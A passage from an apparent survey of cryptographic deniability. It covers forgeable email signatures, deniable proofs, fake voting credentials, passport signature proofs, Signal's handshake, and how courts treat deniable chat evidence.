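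Another difficulty is that a delay function guarantees a number of steps, but the time they take depends on the hardware. An attacker with an unexpectedly fast chip can forge proofs while people still trust them. If Alice allows for such attackers by choosing a larger t, people with ordinary computers need longer to forge a proof, so she has to wait longer before she can plausibly deny it. Anyone who learns the factors of N can forge immediately.

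### Email signatures and published keys

Most email carries a signature under a standard called DKIM. The sender's mail server adds the signature so that the receiving server can detect forged senders. The receiving server normally checks it within minutes, but the signature can still authenticate a stolen message years later. WikiLeaks used DKIM signatures to authenticate emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee and Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. The Associated Press has released a tool for checking leaked emails the same way.

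In 2020, Matthew Green called on Google to publish its old DKIM signing keys. Once a key is public, anyone can sign a fake message with it, so its signatures stop being evidence unless a judge knows that a message existed before the key was published. Publishing keys now would do little to make the emails that WikiLeaks released in 2016 deniable, because many people obtained copies at the time.

Changing keys every few minutes would be impractical because servers look up each other's public keys in the domain name system, where administrators often update entries by hand and other computers keep old copies. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green) solves this with forward-forgeable signatures, which let a signer make past signatures forgeable while keeping the same public key and keeping future signatures secure.

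KeyForge arranges signing keys in a tree. One master key covers two years, and below it are keys for each year, month, day and 15-minute period. Anyone with a key can calculate all the keys below it, but no others. To expire every signature from the start of the first year until 10:00 on 15 March, the server publishes 56 keys (two for months, 14 for days and 40 for 15-minute periods) instead of 7,048 separate keys for 15-minute periods.

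The server signs each message with the key for a period 15 minutes ahead and publishes that key five minutes after the period ends, to allow for inaccurate clocks. Specter and colleagues checked this delay against the leaked mailbox of Clinton's campaign chairman. Of the 48,246 messages with usable timestamps, 47,349 arrived in less than 12 minutes.

This protects the sender from a thief who breaks in and copies old messages, but not from one who watches the mailbox and publishes each message as it arrives. Specter and colleagues therefore designed a stronger version, KeyForge+, which lets anyone ask a mail server to sign a fake message addressed to themselves. A thief watching the mailbox could have requested such a message, so what he publishes isn't convincing. Spammers gain nothing because they can send fakes only to themselves. The requests add communication and complexity, but Specter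 and colleagues show that no protocol can protect against this kind of thief without interaction between the servers.

KeyForge also depends on mail providers to keep publishing their keys. TimeForge, a second design by Specter and colleagues, relies instead on a public timekeeper that regularly signs the current time. Each email carries a proof that either the sender's server signed the message or the prover has the timekeeper's signature on a time at least 15 minutes later. Once the timekeeper signs such a time, anyone can forge the proof. The table compares these designs with Arun and colleagues' short-lived signatures. For comparison, an ordinary RSA DKIM signature takes 256 bytes.

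| Design | What allows forgery | Main risk | Signature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyForge | The mail server publishes old keys | The server stops publishing | 98 or 160 bytes |
| TimeForge | The timekeeper signs a later time | The timekeeper loses its key, or a thief uses it to forge early | 841 bytes |
| Short-lived signature | Anyone does t squarings | Computers are faster or slower than expected | Just over 500 bytes |

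A server could combine the last two, so that a signature becomes forgeable when the timekeeper acts or after t squarings, whichever comes first. Trustworthy timestamps from the first few minutes defeat all three designs.

### Proofs that a large memory can forge

*Space-Deniable Proofs* (Dujmovic, Günther and Pietrzak, 2025) presents proofs designed for smart cards and wireless tags, which have very little storage. Each proof in effect shows that whoever made it either has the secret key or used a large amount of memory. A card doesn't have that much memory, so a card reader at an office door can conclude that the card has the key. But a reader with enough memory can forge the same kind of proof, so its records aren't evidence that anyone used the card.

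The verifier can forge proofs efficiently, so they are deniable even toward a judge who communicates with the verifier during the run. Earlier protocols achieved this by giving the verifier a secret key, but deniability failed if he could show that he didn't know the key. Here he needs no key. Loading the verifier's program onto a trusted device doesn't produce evidence either, because the device would also accept a proof that its holder forged using another computer's memory.

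The main difficulty is that the card has almost no memory but must convincingly fake the part of the proof that shows heavy memory use. Dujmovic and colleagues give two ways to do this. One uses a network of points in which each point's label is a hash of the labels of the points leading to it. A computer that can't store enough labels has to recalculate them repeatedly.

The more practical method uses sparse polynomials, which have a high degree but few terms. For example, x^1000 + 3x^17 + 5 has only three terms, so checking a proposed root modulo a prime takes few multiplications. But standard methods for finding a root produce intermediate polynomials with up to 1,000 coefficients, which the computer must store. In *Space-Lock Puzzles and Verifiable Space-Hard Functions from Root-Finding in Sparse Polynomials*, Döttling, Dujmovic and Joux (2025) argue that such assumptions are better suited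 to forcing people to use memory than to forcing them to spend time.

In a May 2026 revision, Dujmovic and colleagues added an attack by Salil Vadhan on the assumption behind the polynomial method. The attack is subexponential, meaning the computation it needs grows more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem. This weakens the case for the assumption, but the attack isn't necessarily practical. The label-based method doesn't use this assumption.

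Both methods also require the reader to have some assurance that the card is working alone. Otherwise, an impostor could carry a fake card that communicates by radio with a large computer, which would forge the proof.

### Destroying a quantum proof

Bob can always keep a copy of an ordinary proof, so deleting it in front of Alice doesn't show that he no longer has it. A quantum proof can include a state that he can't copy. *How to Delete Without a Trace* defines certified deniability for such proofs. Anyone can check the proof while it exists. Bob can later destroy it with a measurement and send Alice the result as a deletion certificate. If she accepts the certificate, Bob could have produced everything he has left without ever receiving the proof.

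The definition follows Pass's and compares two pairs:

(H, D^H(x, w)) and (H, S^H(x)).

H is the random oracle, and x, w and S are again the statement, the witness and the simulator. D is what a cheating receiver still has after the deletion, or a blank if Alice rejects his certificate. As in Pass's definition, the two pairs must be indistinguishable. For signatures, the definition also requires deletion to hide how many signatures Bob received.

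This is stricter than the guarantee of earlier revocable signatures, which ensure only that Bob can't produce a valid signature after deleting his. In a scheme by Morimae, Poremba and Yamakawa, for example, the signature consists of a quantum state and an ordinary signature on both the message and a key for checking that state. Bob can destroy the quantum state and keep the ordinary signature, which still proves that Alice signed the message. *How to Delete Without a Trace* points out that all existing schemes had this weakness.

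The quantum part of that earlier scheme shows how a deletion certificate can work. Alice prepares a state that combines two secret strings, say 01 and 11, with either a plus or a minus sign between them. An ordinary measurement gives Bob one of the strings but destroys the sign. Another measurement reveals information about the sign but destroys both strings. For these strings, it gives 00 or 01 if the sign is plus, and 10 or 11 if it is minus. Bob sends this result as his certificate, and Alice checks it against the sign she chose.

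If Bob reads a string first, his certificate is random and passes with probability 1/2. If he does this with forty states, all forty certificates pass about once in a trillion attempts.

Forcing Bob to forget strings avoids Pass's impossibility result. Ordinarily, if a simulator makes up a hash value, a judge can detect this by looking up the true one. A quantum simulator can make up the hash value at an input containing one of the secret strings. After a valid deletion, neither Bob nor the judge knows that string, so they can't look up the true value to show that the simulator's value is false.

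However, Bob can cheat on just one of the forty states, keeping one string and still passing with probability 1/2. In the simplest construction, the simulator changes the hash for only one of the states, so Bob has about one chance in 80 of both passing and being able to detect the change. That probability is far too high for a cryptographic guarantee. *How to Delete Without a Trace* achieves the full definition for both proofs and signatures by modifying the Fiat–Shamir transform. Its signatures also require one-way functions.

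The security proofs rely on a random oracle that the parties can query with quantum states. The paper shows that a security proof that treats the attacker's program as a black box can't establish certified deniability without such an oracle. In practice, Bob also needs a quantum memory that preserves the proof until he deletes it. Alice depends on Bob to delete the proof, because he can show it to a judge until he does, and a judge who checks it before then will remember the result.

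Alice at least learns whether Bob has complied. If a coercer makes him examine the proof with a device that records evidence, recording the relevant hash inputs can prevent him from producing a valid certificate, and Alice can then tell that something is wrong. This would suit a contract that both parties want to be enforceable in court while it lasts but to leave no evidence afterwards.

### Conversations that the participants can confirm later

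People may also want to give up their deniability. For example, Alice and Bob's chat history might provide an alibi, but a deniable protocol would have let them forge it. *NOTRY* ("Not-on-the-Record-Yet"), by Wang, Cohney and colleagues, describes a messaging protocol that keeps a conversation deniable until both participants agree to confirm it.

The protocol builds on designated-verifier proofs, to which it adds a number X and two public bases, g and h. Alice's proof to Bob has the following form:

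"The statement is true and I know the exponent of X to base g, or I know Bob's secret key and the exponent of X to base h."

At first, this is an ordinary designated-verifier proof, because outsiders don't know which exponent its author knows. Alice can later confirm the proof by showing that she knows the exponent to base g. If Bob forged it, he can show that he knows the exponent to base h. Proving the statement again would not confirm the earlier proof, which could still be a forgery.

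Nobody can know both exponents without knowing how g and h are related. In the toy group, let g = 2, h = 3 and X = 9. Since 9 is both 2^5 and 3^2, someone who knew both exponents could calculate 5/2, which is 8 modulo 11, and discover that 3 = 2^8. With large numbers, finding this relationship would amount to solving a discrete logarithm problem. The protocol's designers can choose g and h by hashing fixed text, so everyone can see that they didn't pick bases with a known relationship.

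NOTRY divides the exponent between the participants so that neither can confirm the conversation alone. Alice might choose 3 and contribute 2^3 = 8, while Bob chooses 2 and contributes 2^2 = 4. The product is 32, which reduces to 9 modulo 23, and its exponent is 3 + 2 = 5. They can later prove together that they know this exponent.

Confirmation is useful only if the judge has a reliable record of the encrypted messages. Otherwise, Alice and Bob could invent a conversation and confirm it to create a false alibi. Wang and colleagues assume that such a record exists and leave its design to others. Both participants must also retain the secrets they need for confirmation.

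NOTRY's key exchange requires about eight times as much computation and communication as Signal's, but takes only slightly more than a millisecond on a modern computer. Confirming each additional message adds 32 bytes to what the judge receives. Wang and colleagues prove that the protocol has on-line deniability until the participants confirm the conversation. Their proof uses a special random oracle model and an assumption, related to discrete logarithms, that a quantum computer could break.

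The ability to confirm a conversation also creates a new way to pressure users. Users of an ordinary deniable protocol can truthfully say they have no cryptographic proof of what they wrote. NOTRY users can say this only if at least one of them has deleted the secret needed for confirmation, and they may have to persuade a court that the secret is gone.

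## Votes, passports and private messages

An online voter should be able to check that her vote counts, but not prove to anyone else how she voted. Many voting systems let her check with a cryptographic receipt, which a vote buyer or an abusive partner can then demand to see. Estonia lets voters replace a coerced vote by voting again later, but this doesn't help if the coercer waits until just before voting closes or keeps the voter's identity card until the election is over.

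Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed fake credentials. A voter gets one real credential and as many fake ones as she wants. Votes cast with a fake credential look normal, but the tally leaves them out, so she can give a fake to a coercer and vote in private with the real one. She has to know which credential is real without being able to prove it. She also needs protection against a dishonest registration office, which could give her only fakes and keep the real credential to vote in her name.

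### Two ways to print the same receipt

*TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems with paper. TRIP is the registration stage of the Votegral voting system. The voter registers in person, typically once every several elections, and makes her credentials at a kiosk in a privacy booth. She makes her real credential in four steps.

1. She scans a ticket from the check-in desk.
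2. The kiosk prints a symbol and a code that contains a commitment.
3. She picks an envelope with the same symbol and scans the code on it, which contains a random challenge.
4. The kiosk prints the response and a code for checking out.

To make a fake, she scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints the whole receipt at once. Either way, she puts the receipt in its envelope and marks it with a pen so that she can recognise it later.

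Each credential has its own key pair, but all of them carry the same tag, an encryption of the real credential's public key. Each credential's receipt is a transcript of a proof that the tag encrypts that credential's public key, which is true only for the real credential.

A toy version uses the same group as before, with p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2. The election authority's secret key is 3, its public key is 2^3 = 8, and the real credential's public key is 13. The kiosk picks k = 4 and makes the tag (2^4, 13·8^4), which reduces to (16, 3). To prove that the tag encrypts 13, it shows that the same exponent turns 2 into 16 and 8 into 3/13, which is 2. In effect, it runs Schnorr's protocol twice with the same random number. For a fake credential with the public key 9, the exponent would have to turn 8 into 3/9, which is 8. That takes the exponent 1, but turning 2 into 16 takes 4, so the claim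 that the tag encrypts 9 is false.

| | Real credential | Fake credential |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 13 | 9 |
| Tag | (16, 3) | (16, 3) |
| First | The kiosk prints the commitment (18, 13) | The voter scans the challenge 5 |
| Second | The voter scans the challenge 3 | The kiosk picks the response 2 |
| Last | The kiosk computes the response 7, using k = 4 | The kiosk computes the commitment (16, 4) |
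| Both sides of the first check | 13 | 4 |
| Both sides of the second check | 12 | 18 |

Both receipts pass when the voter's phone checks them at home. She knows which one is real because she saw the kiosk print its commitment before she chose an envelope, but the receipts don't show that order.

A forged Schnorr transcript is indistinguishable from a real one, even to someone who knows the secret. In Votegral, however, anyone who can decrypt the tag can see which claim is false, so the system splits the decryption key among several servers. After the election, the servers shuffle and disguise the tags and votes, then count only the votes whose keys match a tag.

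*TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the design, credits the idea of using the order of the steps to Moran and Naor, who had earlier used it for voting machines. Their voters had to type random words as the challenge. TRIP uses preprinted envelopes instead because people are bad at making up random numbers. The matching symbol forces the voter to wait for the commitment, so she should notice if a dishonest kiosk later asks for the envelope first.

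Only a voter under coercion has to trust the kiosk, because the registration office could tell the coercer which credential is real. She also can't be allowed to use a phone in the booth, because she could film the order of printing, or hash the commitment and use the result to choose an envelope.

### Testing fake credentials on voters

In *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) tested TRIP on 150 people recruited in a suburban park in Boston. Each participant watched a video, made credentials at a mock kiosk, activated the real one on a phone and cast a mock vote. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to five groups of 30. Two groups used a dishonest kiosk that silently led them through the steps for a fake credential when they wanted a real one. Two groups saw a longer video that explained how to spot a hacked kiosk.

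| Group | Kiosk | Warning in the video | Told staff about a problem | Mentioned one in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real credentials only | Honest | No | 0% | 10% |
| Real and fake | Honest | No | 0% | 7% |
| Real and fake | Honest | Yes | 0% | 7% |
| Real and fake | Dishonest | No | 10% | 20% |
| Real and fake | Dishonest | Yes | 47% | 57% |

If each voter independently has a 10% chance of reporting a dishonest kiosk, the kiosk has about a 12% chance of cheating 20 voters without being reported. If each voter's chance of reporting is 47%, the kiosk's chance falls to about 1 in 300,000. The groups that saw the warning tended to rate the system as less usable, although the difference was not statistically significant.

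A voter's report of a dishonest kiosk is also hard to verify. The kiosk's receipt looks like an ordinary fake credential, which the voter could have made on purpose. An official can't tell from the receipt whether her report is true and would have to test the kiosk.

Of the 120 people who learned about fake credentials, all but about five seemed to understand them. Ninety-two chose to make at least one, and 83 of these voted with their real credential as instructed. Of the other nine, one had thrown the real credential away and eight had marked theirs distinctly. Merino and colleagues could not determine why those eight used the wrong one, but some may have been role-playing, treating the researcher as a coercer.

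Overall, 83% of the participants made, activated and used their credentials correctly without help. Earlier studies found success rates of 60% for Prêt à Voter and 50% for Scantegrity II, two in-person systems that also combine verification with coercion resistance. STAR-Vote, which doesn't resist coercion, reached 93%.

About a quarter of participants said they or someone they knew had experienced coercion or vote buying, most often by a family member. A relative can easily keep a voter's phone or identity card until the polls close, which favours fake credentials over Estonia's method. But only 53% of those who learned about fake credentials said they would make one in a real election, and only 59% of participants were willing to lock up their devices before entering the booth.

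The study could not test how people behave under real coercion, or whether they remember years later which device holds the real credential. *Votegral* (Merino, 2025) still describes the evidence on the usability of fake credentials as limited.

### Proving a passport signature without showing it

The chip in an electronic passport holds the owner's name, date of birth, citizenship and photograph. It also holds a list of hashes of this data, signed by the issuing country. A border officer's reader checks the signature to make sure nobody has altered the data.

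Monnerat, Pasini and Vaudenay (2009), in *Efficient Deniable Authentication for Signatures*, point out that a dishonest passport reader can keep the signature and sell or publish it with the data. This can harm the passport holder even if the data is not very secret. If neighbours gossip about her age, she can say that they are wrong, but she can no longer deny her date of birth once the signature is public.

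Access controls don't solve this. The basic kind only checks that the reader has seen the passport's first page. A stricter kind protects extra data such as fingerprints but leaves the signed list of hashes readable, so someone who obtains a copy of the protected data elsewhere can use the list to confirm that it is genuine.

Monnerat and colleagues propose that the passport chip keep the signature secret and prove that it has one. Undeniable signatures wouldn't work because confirming them requires the signing key, which the issuing country can't put in every passport.

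With an RSA signature, the country publishes a modulus N and an exponent e. A valid signature s on a hash h satisfies s^e = h modulo N. For example, if N = 33, e = 7 and h = 5, the signature is s = 26, because 26^7 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 33.

1. The reader picks a random challenge, say 2, and sends a commitment to it.
2. The chip picks a random number, say 4, and sends Y = 4^7, which reduces to 16.
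3. The reader opens its commitment, and the chip checks that it contains 2.
4. The chip sends z = 4·26^2, which reduces to 31.
5. The reader accepts if z^7 = Y·h^2. Both sides reduce to 4.

The reader can forge this record without the passport. It keeps the challenge 2, picks z = 7 and calculates Y = 7^7/5^2, which reduces to 13. Both sides of the check then equal 28. The reader can do the same with the hash of an invented date of birth, so publishing the record proves nothing about the owner.

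Like Goldreich and Kahan's verifier, the reader commits to its challenge before seeing Y, so it can't compute the challenge by hashing Y. The commitment can be a simple hash, which keeps the protocol at four messages. Monnerat and colleagues also give a version that uses a trapdoor commitment instead. If the reader knew the trapdoor, it could send its commitment, wait for Y, and then open the commitment to a hash of Y. To prevent this, the chip creates the commitment key itself, which adds a fifth message.

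An impostor without the signature can prepare for only one challenge per run. If the RSA public exponent e is 65,537, a common choice, 16-bit challenges give him a one in 65,536 chance of success per run. If e is 3, also common, he succeeds at least a third of the time, however long the challenges are, so the chip has to repeat the proof. The proof adds little work for a chip that already performs RSA calculations, and the issuing country can sign passports as before. A similar protocol, based on Schnorr's, works for other common types of signature.

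This proof is deniable only off-line. A designated-verifier proof would also protect against a live outsider, but the chip would need a trustworthy public key for each reader. The planned system of reader keys covered only countries that had an agreement with the passport's home country, so travellers would have been protected only in friendly countries. Monnerat and colleagues found this strange and chose weaker protection that works with every reader.

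### Authentication that either side can forge

In the late 1990s, Dwork, Naor and Sahai introduced deniable authentication for messages. The receiver encrypts the message and a random number with the sender's public key, and the sender authenticates the message by showing that she can recover the number. The receiver chose the number, so he could have written her answer himself. A dishonest receiver might pass on a ciphertext that somebody else made, so the sender first commits to the number and reveals it only after the receiver has shown that he knows it.

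Off-the-Record Messaging (OTR) brought deniability to online chat in 2004. Its users agree on a shared key, and the sender attaches a tag that she calculates from the key and the message. As a simplified example, suppose the shared key is 12 and the tag is the key times the message, modulo 23. Alice sends the message 5 with the tag 60, which reduces to 14. Bob can replace the message with 6 and calculate the tag 72, which reduces to 3. Both tags are equally valid. (Anyone could work out the key from this toy tag, which real tags prevent.)

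The tag therefore convinces Bob but nobody else. OTR also publishes old authentication keys, so outsiders could have forged the messages too. KeyForge later applied the same idea to email.

Tags let Alice deny what she wrote. To deny that she talked to Bob at all, she also needs the handshake that creates their shared key to be deniable. A signed handshake, as in SIGMA, would not let her do that.

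### Signal's handshake

Billions of people use the Signal protocol through apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. *A Deniability Analysis of Signal's Initial Handshake PQXDH* (Fiedler and Janson, 2024) traces the protocol's handshake from a derivative of OTR to X3DH, which Signal replaced with PQXDH in 2023.

In X3DH, Bob's phone uploads several public keys to a server so Alice can write to him while he is offline. In the toy group, suppose Bob has the long-term secret 3 and the medium-term secret 4, with public keys 8 and 16. Alice has the long-term secret 7 and creates a temporary secret, 5, with public keys 13 and 9. The table shows how they both compute the same three numbers, which they hash to get the shared key. The real protocol normally adds a fourth number, from a key that Bob uses only once.

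| Keys combined | Alice computes | Bob computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's long-term, Bob's medium-term | 16^7 | 13^4 | 18 |
| Alice's temporary, Bob's long-term | 8^5 | 9^3 | 16 |
| Alice's temporary, Bob's medium-term | 16^5 | 9^4 | 6 |

Bob could have made up the temporary secret 5 and calculated everything else from his own secrets and Alice's public key, so the record isn't evidence that she wrote to him. Alice can also fake a handshake with Bob, using the public keys on the server. Bob signs his medium-term key before he knows who will write to him, and Alice can copy the signature.

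A quantum computer could calculate the secrets from the public keys. PQXDH therefore adds a quantum-resistant encryption key to Bob's upload. Alice uses it to send him a random secret, which they both mix into the shared key. This protects today's messages from someone who stores them until quantum computers are available.

### What the 2024 and 2025 analyses found

Fiedler and Janson found that PQXDH gives Bob weaker deniability than X3DH, because he signs the new encryption keys, including those he uses only once. In X3DH, Alice can fake a handshake with an invented one-time key. In PQXDH, she needs a one-time key signed by Bob that the judge doesn't already know about. If she has one, PQXDH can offer the same deniability as X3DH, though their proof needs an extra assumption.

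The proof assumes that anyone who creates a valid ciphertext knows the secret inside it. Otherwise, a dishonest Alice might send Bob a ciphertext that a judge had prepared, much as in the attack on SKEME. Signal's implementation doesn't satisfy this assumption, although a variant of the same encryption scheme does. This leaves a gap in the proof, but Fiedler and Janson don't present a working attack.

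Katsumata, Niot and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *Comprehensive Deniability Analysis of Signal Handshake Protocols* (2025). They asked only whether people can deny a particular conversation, whereas Fiedler and Janson also wanted Bob to be able to deny uploading his keys, and therefore deny using Signal at all.

Katsumata and colleagues distinguish local deniability, which protects one participant against an accusation by the other, from global deniability, which lets both deny the conversation even when an outsider accuses them. They also distinguish accusers who follow the protocol from those who cheat. The table shows their results. RingXKEM is a proposed handshake that uses only quantum-resistant cryptography.

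| Deniability | X3DH and PQXDH, ordinary judge | PQXDH, quantum judge | RingXKEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, accuser follows the protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global, accuser follows the protocol | Yes, with an exception | Yes, with an exception | Yes |
| Local, accuser cheats | Yes | Unknown | Only if the accuser is the sender |
| Global, accuser cheats | Yes, with an exception | Unknown | Only if the accuser is the sender |

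The exception arises when Bob has been offline so long that senders have used up his one-time keys. The server then gives out a last-resort key, whose secret stays on his phone until he uploads a new batch. If someone seizes the phone before then, a judge can use the secret to show that he took part.

The quantum column covers an accuser who records a handshake today and years later shows it to a judge who has a quantum computer. Katsumata and colleagues call this "harvest now, judge later" and were the first to prove that PQXDH withstands it, provided the accuser followed the protocol. For accusers who deviate from the protocol, they could not find a proof without assumptions that would leave the forging algorithm impractical to build.

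### Replacing the rest of the handshake

PQXDH still relies on the older keys to establish who is talking, so a future quantum attacker could impersonate people. Quantum-resistant signatures would fix this, but *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) warns that ordinary ones can produce transferable proof that two people communicated. The direct replacement would be a scheme that lets two parties calculate a shared secret from each other's public keys, as in X3DH. *HDKEM* (2026) notes that no efficient lattice-based scheme of this kind is available.

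RingXKEM uses ring signatures, which show that a member of a group signed but not which one. If the group is Alice and Bob, the signature convinces only Bob, as a designated-verifier proof would.

Compact lattice signatures are hard to build if they must hide the signer perfectly, so Katsumata and colleagues relax that requirement. The usual definition requires a judge to give any verdict with almost the same probability for real and forged evidence. Theirs allows the probability for real evidence to be up to μ times as high, where μ should be close to 1. With μ = 1.1, real evidence could make a verdict at most 10% more likely, apart from a small error. They argue that the accused only has to show that a forger could have produced the evidence, not that a forger would have produced it as often. The relaxed definition allowed them to build ring signatures from Falcon, an existing quantum-resistant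 scheme, with signing at least 32 times faster than in earlier work.

Another approach uses split KEMs, in which both parties' keys contribute to the encryption of a shared secret. In *Practical Deniable Post-Quantum X3DH*, Niot (2025) presents new versions to address the size problems of an earlier design, but says that a full replacement for X3DH remains elusive.

All these results concern judges who examine the evidence afterwards. Fiedler and Janson cite Unger and Goldberg's argument that a handshake can't have on-line deniability if it both works while one party is offline and keeps old conversations secret when long-term keys leak. Signal needs both features, so Bob can still collect evidence with the help of a live judge, or with a trusted device as in the attestation attack.

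## What a judge can infer from a deniable transcript

Suppose Bob has neither a live judge nor a trusted device. Alice has convinced him that a statement is true, and afterwards he can bring a judge only a deniable transcript and his own word. The transcript is no evidence, because Bob could have written it without her. Bob's testimony is still some evidence, and its weight depends on how far the judge trusts him.

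### Putting a number on trust

Suppose the judge initially thinks that Alice's statement is as likely to be true as false, and that Bob is honest with probability 0.9. An honest Bob shows a transcript only if he questioned Alice and accepted her answers. A dishonest Bob shows one whether or not the statement is true, forging it if necessary. For simplicity, assume that Alice would have proved the statement to Bob if it were true.

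If the statement is true, Bob shows a passing transcript whether or not he is honest. If it is false, an honest Bob almost never has one, because the protocol is sound. The judge then sees a transcript only if Bob is dishonest, which has probability 0.1. The judge is therefore about ten times as likely to see a transcript if the statement is true. By Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies the prior odds by this likelihood ratio. The odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, so the probability that the statement is true is 10/11, or about 0.91.

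All of this increase comes from trust in Bob. If he had shown no transcript and just said "Alice convinced me", the calculation would be the same, since a dishonest Bob can forge a transcript as easily as he can lie. The table shows how the result changes with his reputation.

| Probability that Bob is honest | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
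| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 |

The judge's conclusion also depends on his prior belief. If he had given the statement a 1% chance of being true, and Bob is honest with probability 0.9, Bob's word would raise that chance to about 9%.

Now suppose Carol, whom the judge trusts as much as Bob, questions Alice separately and is also convinced. If her honesty is independent of Bob's, the two ratios multiply to 100, and the probability rises from 0.91 to about 0.99. But if Carol believes the statement only because Bob showed her his transcript, her testimony adds nothing, even if she is completely honest. It also adds nothing if the same person would have bribed both of them or neither.

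A judge can rely on a transferable proof even if a known liar hands it to him. Suppose a forger has at most a 2^(−40) chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement across all the attempts he can make. The likelihood ratio is then at least a trillion. A judge who initially gave the statement a 1% chance of being true would, after seeing the proof, have less than one chance in ten billion of being wrong to accept it.

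### Checking a proof and believing a report

Philosophers have debated a similar difference in mathematics. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if an expert can be convinced by considering its steps, without relying on anyone's testimony. The paper uses this idea to explain why mathematicians don't publish some arguments that rely on random choices, even when the chance of error is tiny.

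The main example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime. The tester picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. A prime passes every time, while a number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices. Twenty random choices therefore reduce the chance of error to at most 4^(−20), or 2^(−40), the same as for forty coin flips at the cave.

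For 91, the calculation is to raise a chosen number to the 45th power, divide by 91, and check whether the remainder is 1 or 90. Although 91 is 7·13, 18 of the 90 smaller numbers pass, including 9, 10, 12 and 16. An author could publish these four calculations as evidence that 91 is prime, and a reader who checked them would find them all correct. Four numbers chosen at random have only a 1 in 625 chance of all passing, but the reader can't tell whether the author chose at random or discarded the numbers that failed, as the jealous reporter did with his bad takes. Using a fixed public list of numbers doesn't always help, because an author who is free to choose which number to test for primality can look for a composite that passes with every number on the list.

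Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can pick their own random numbers and rerun the test. On this view, readers don't need the author's particular choices, because the author passes on a method that lets any competent reader become convinced without trusting anyone.

Jackson's reply works for prime numbers, but it doesn't help a judge who has Bob's transcript. Anyone can test 91 again, but only Alice can answer new challenges about her secret, and she may refuse. Bob's account is more like a report of an experiment that nobody else can repeat. Easwaran points out that scientists routinely accept reports of experiments on the author's word, including a few that are impossible to reproduce.

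### How courts handle records that anyone could forge

Leiken and Park point out that a court would have almost no evidence left if it excluded everything someone could have forged. Witnesses can lie, and people can fake letters and photographs or plant objects at crime scenes.

American federal courts require evidence to be relevant, meaning it has "a tendency to make a fact more or less probable". Leiken and Park note that this rule is implicitly Bayesian. In the example, the judge can admit Bob's transcript together with his testimony because their combined likelihood ratio is not 1.

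The party presenting a chat must also authenticate it, which means something different in court than in cryptography. The party has to offer enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that the chat is more likely than not what the party says it is. Usually the owner of the phone testifies that this is a conversation she had with the defendant. She risks prosecution for perjury if she lies, and the other side can cross-examine her. Or a certified expert can copy the data from her phone, in which case the other side must receive notice and have a chance to object. Either way, the jury decides how much weight the chat deserves.

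In Leiken and Park's example, Dan is on trial for stealing Wendy's wallet, and Wendy has a handwritten note in which he demands $100 for the wallet's return. If she had a Signal chat instead, the prosecutor would follow the same steps to introduce it as evidence. Dan's lawyer would gain little by explaining that Signal is deniable. But if the chat on Dan's phone didn't match the one on Wendy's, the lawyer could point this out without knowing any cryptography.

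Disputes about forgery are much older than deniable messaging. In the 1940s, the former American official Alger Hiss argued that key typed documents in the case against him were forgeries. Experts disagreed, and the court let the jury weigh the documents along with the other evidence. Leiken and Park say it is still unclear whether anyone forged the documents.

One proposal is to judge a communication system by its credibility, which depends on three things: how long it keeps messages by default, how easy it is to forge them, and how good a forgery must be to convince the people whose judgment matters. The last varies with the situation. For example, an edited photograph might fool someone's friends but not a forensic analyst.

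The earlier calculation depends on how easy it is to forge a chat. Suppose only half of the dishonest people in Bob's position can do it. If the statement is false, the judge then sees a chat with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, so the likelihood ratio doubles to 20 and the probability that the statement is true rises to about 0.95. The chat is now evidence in its own right, because forging one is harder than lying.

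A cryptographer calls a messaging protocol deniable if an efficient forging algorithm exists, but ordinary users usually have no convenient way to run it. In *Real-World Deniability in Messaging*, Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan (2025) add that a judge may examine Bob's whole phone and data from the server, as well as the encrypted messages. Signal's server normally checks who is sending each message, so Bob can't simply have it deliver a fake message from Alice. He would have to alter the app's stored messages, which few people know how to do.

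### What judges have done

*Cryptographic Deniability* reports a review of 228 American court cases that mention WhatsApp, which uses Signal's protocol. The chats were major evidence in 79 cases and minor evidence in 76, and the other 73 mentioned WhatsApp for unrelated reasons. No judge rejected a chat because someone could have forged it. In one case, the defendant objected that WhatsApp messages were unreliable, and the court replied that reliability was a matter for the jury. In another, the defendant had deleted some messages and claimed that the recipients' screenshots were fake, but analysts recovered nearly identical messages from the defendant's own phone.

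Collins and colleagues did a similar review in Switzerland. They read 341 criminal decisions in French or Italian that contained the word "WhatsApp". Of these, 140 used chats as evidence. Someone disputed the messages in only two of those 140, and the judges rejected neither chat.

In the first, a woman said that somebody might have altered the messages or the sender's name. The judges found this unconvincing and refused to order an analysis of the phones. They added that even if she hadn't written the messages, this would not be enough to suspect the other party of a crime. In the second, a man said that an impostor had written to the victim from a new phone number. Considering the content of the messages and how elaborate such a scheme would have to be, the judges concluded that he had written them. In a separate case, judges counted the disappearance of WhatsApp messages from a defendant's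 phone as a further sign of guilt.

These reviews show that judges readily admit deniable chats, but not how often this leads to mistakes, because nobody knows how many of the chats were forged. They also don't show how a judge would respond to a well-argued cryptographic defence, since nobody offered one in these cases. Leiken and Park know of no case in which a forged transcript from a secure messaging app came up as evidence.

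Collins and colleagues conclude that cryptographic deniability has no effect in court, and that developers should either make it practical or stop claiming to offer it. Leiken and Park conclude from the same cases that deniability is working. In their view, its purpose is to prevent anyone from settling the matter with a cryptographic signature, so that the court has to rely on witnesses and other evidence.

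The probability example supports Leiken and Park's position on whether judges should admit the chats. A judge who fully understood the cryptography could still admit a chat when a credible witness vouches for it. The greater danger is that jurors give the chats too much weight. Leiken and Park acknowledge that jurors naturally consider whether a witness is lying, but may not think about forgery when they read a chat.

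### What jurors and users believe

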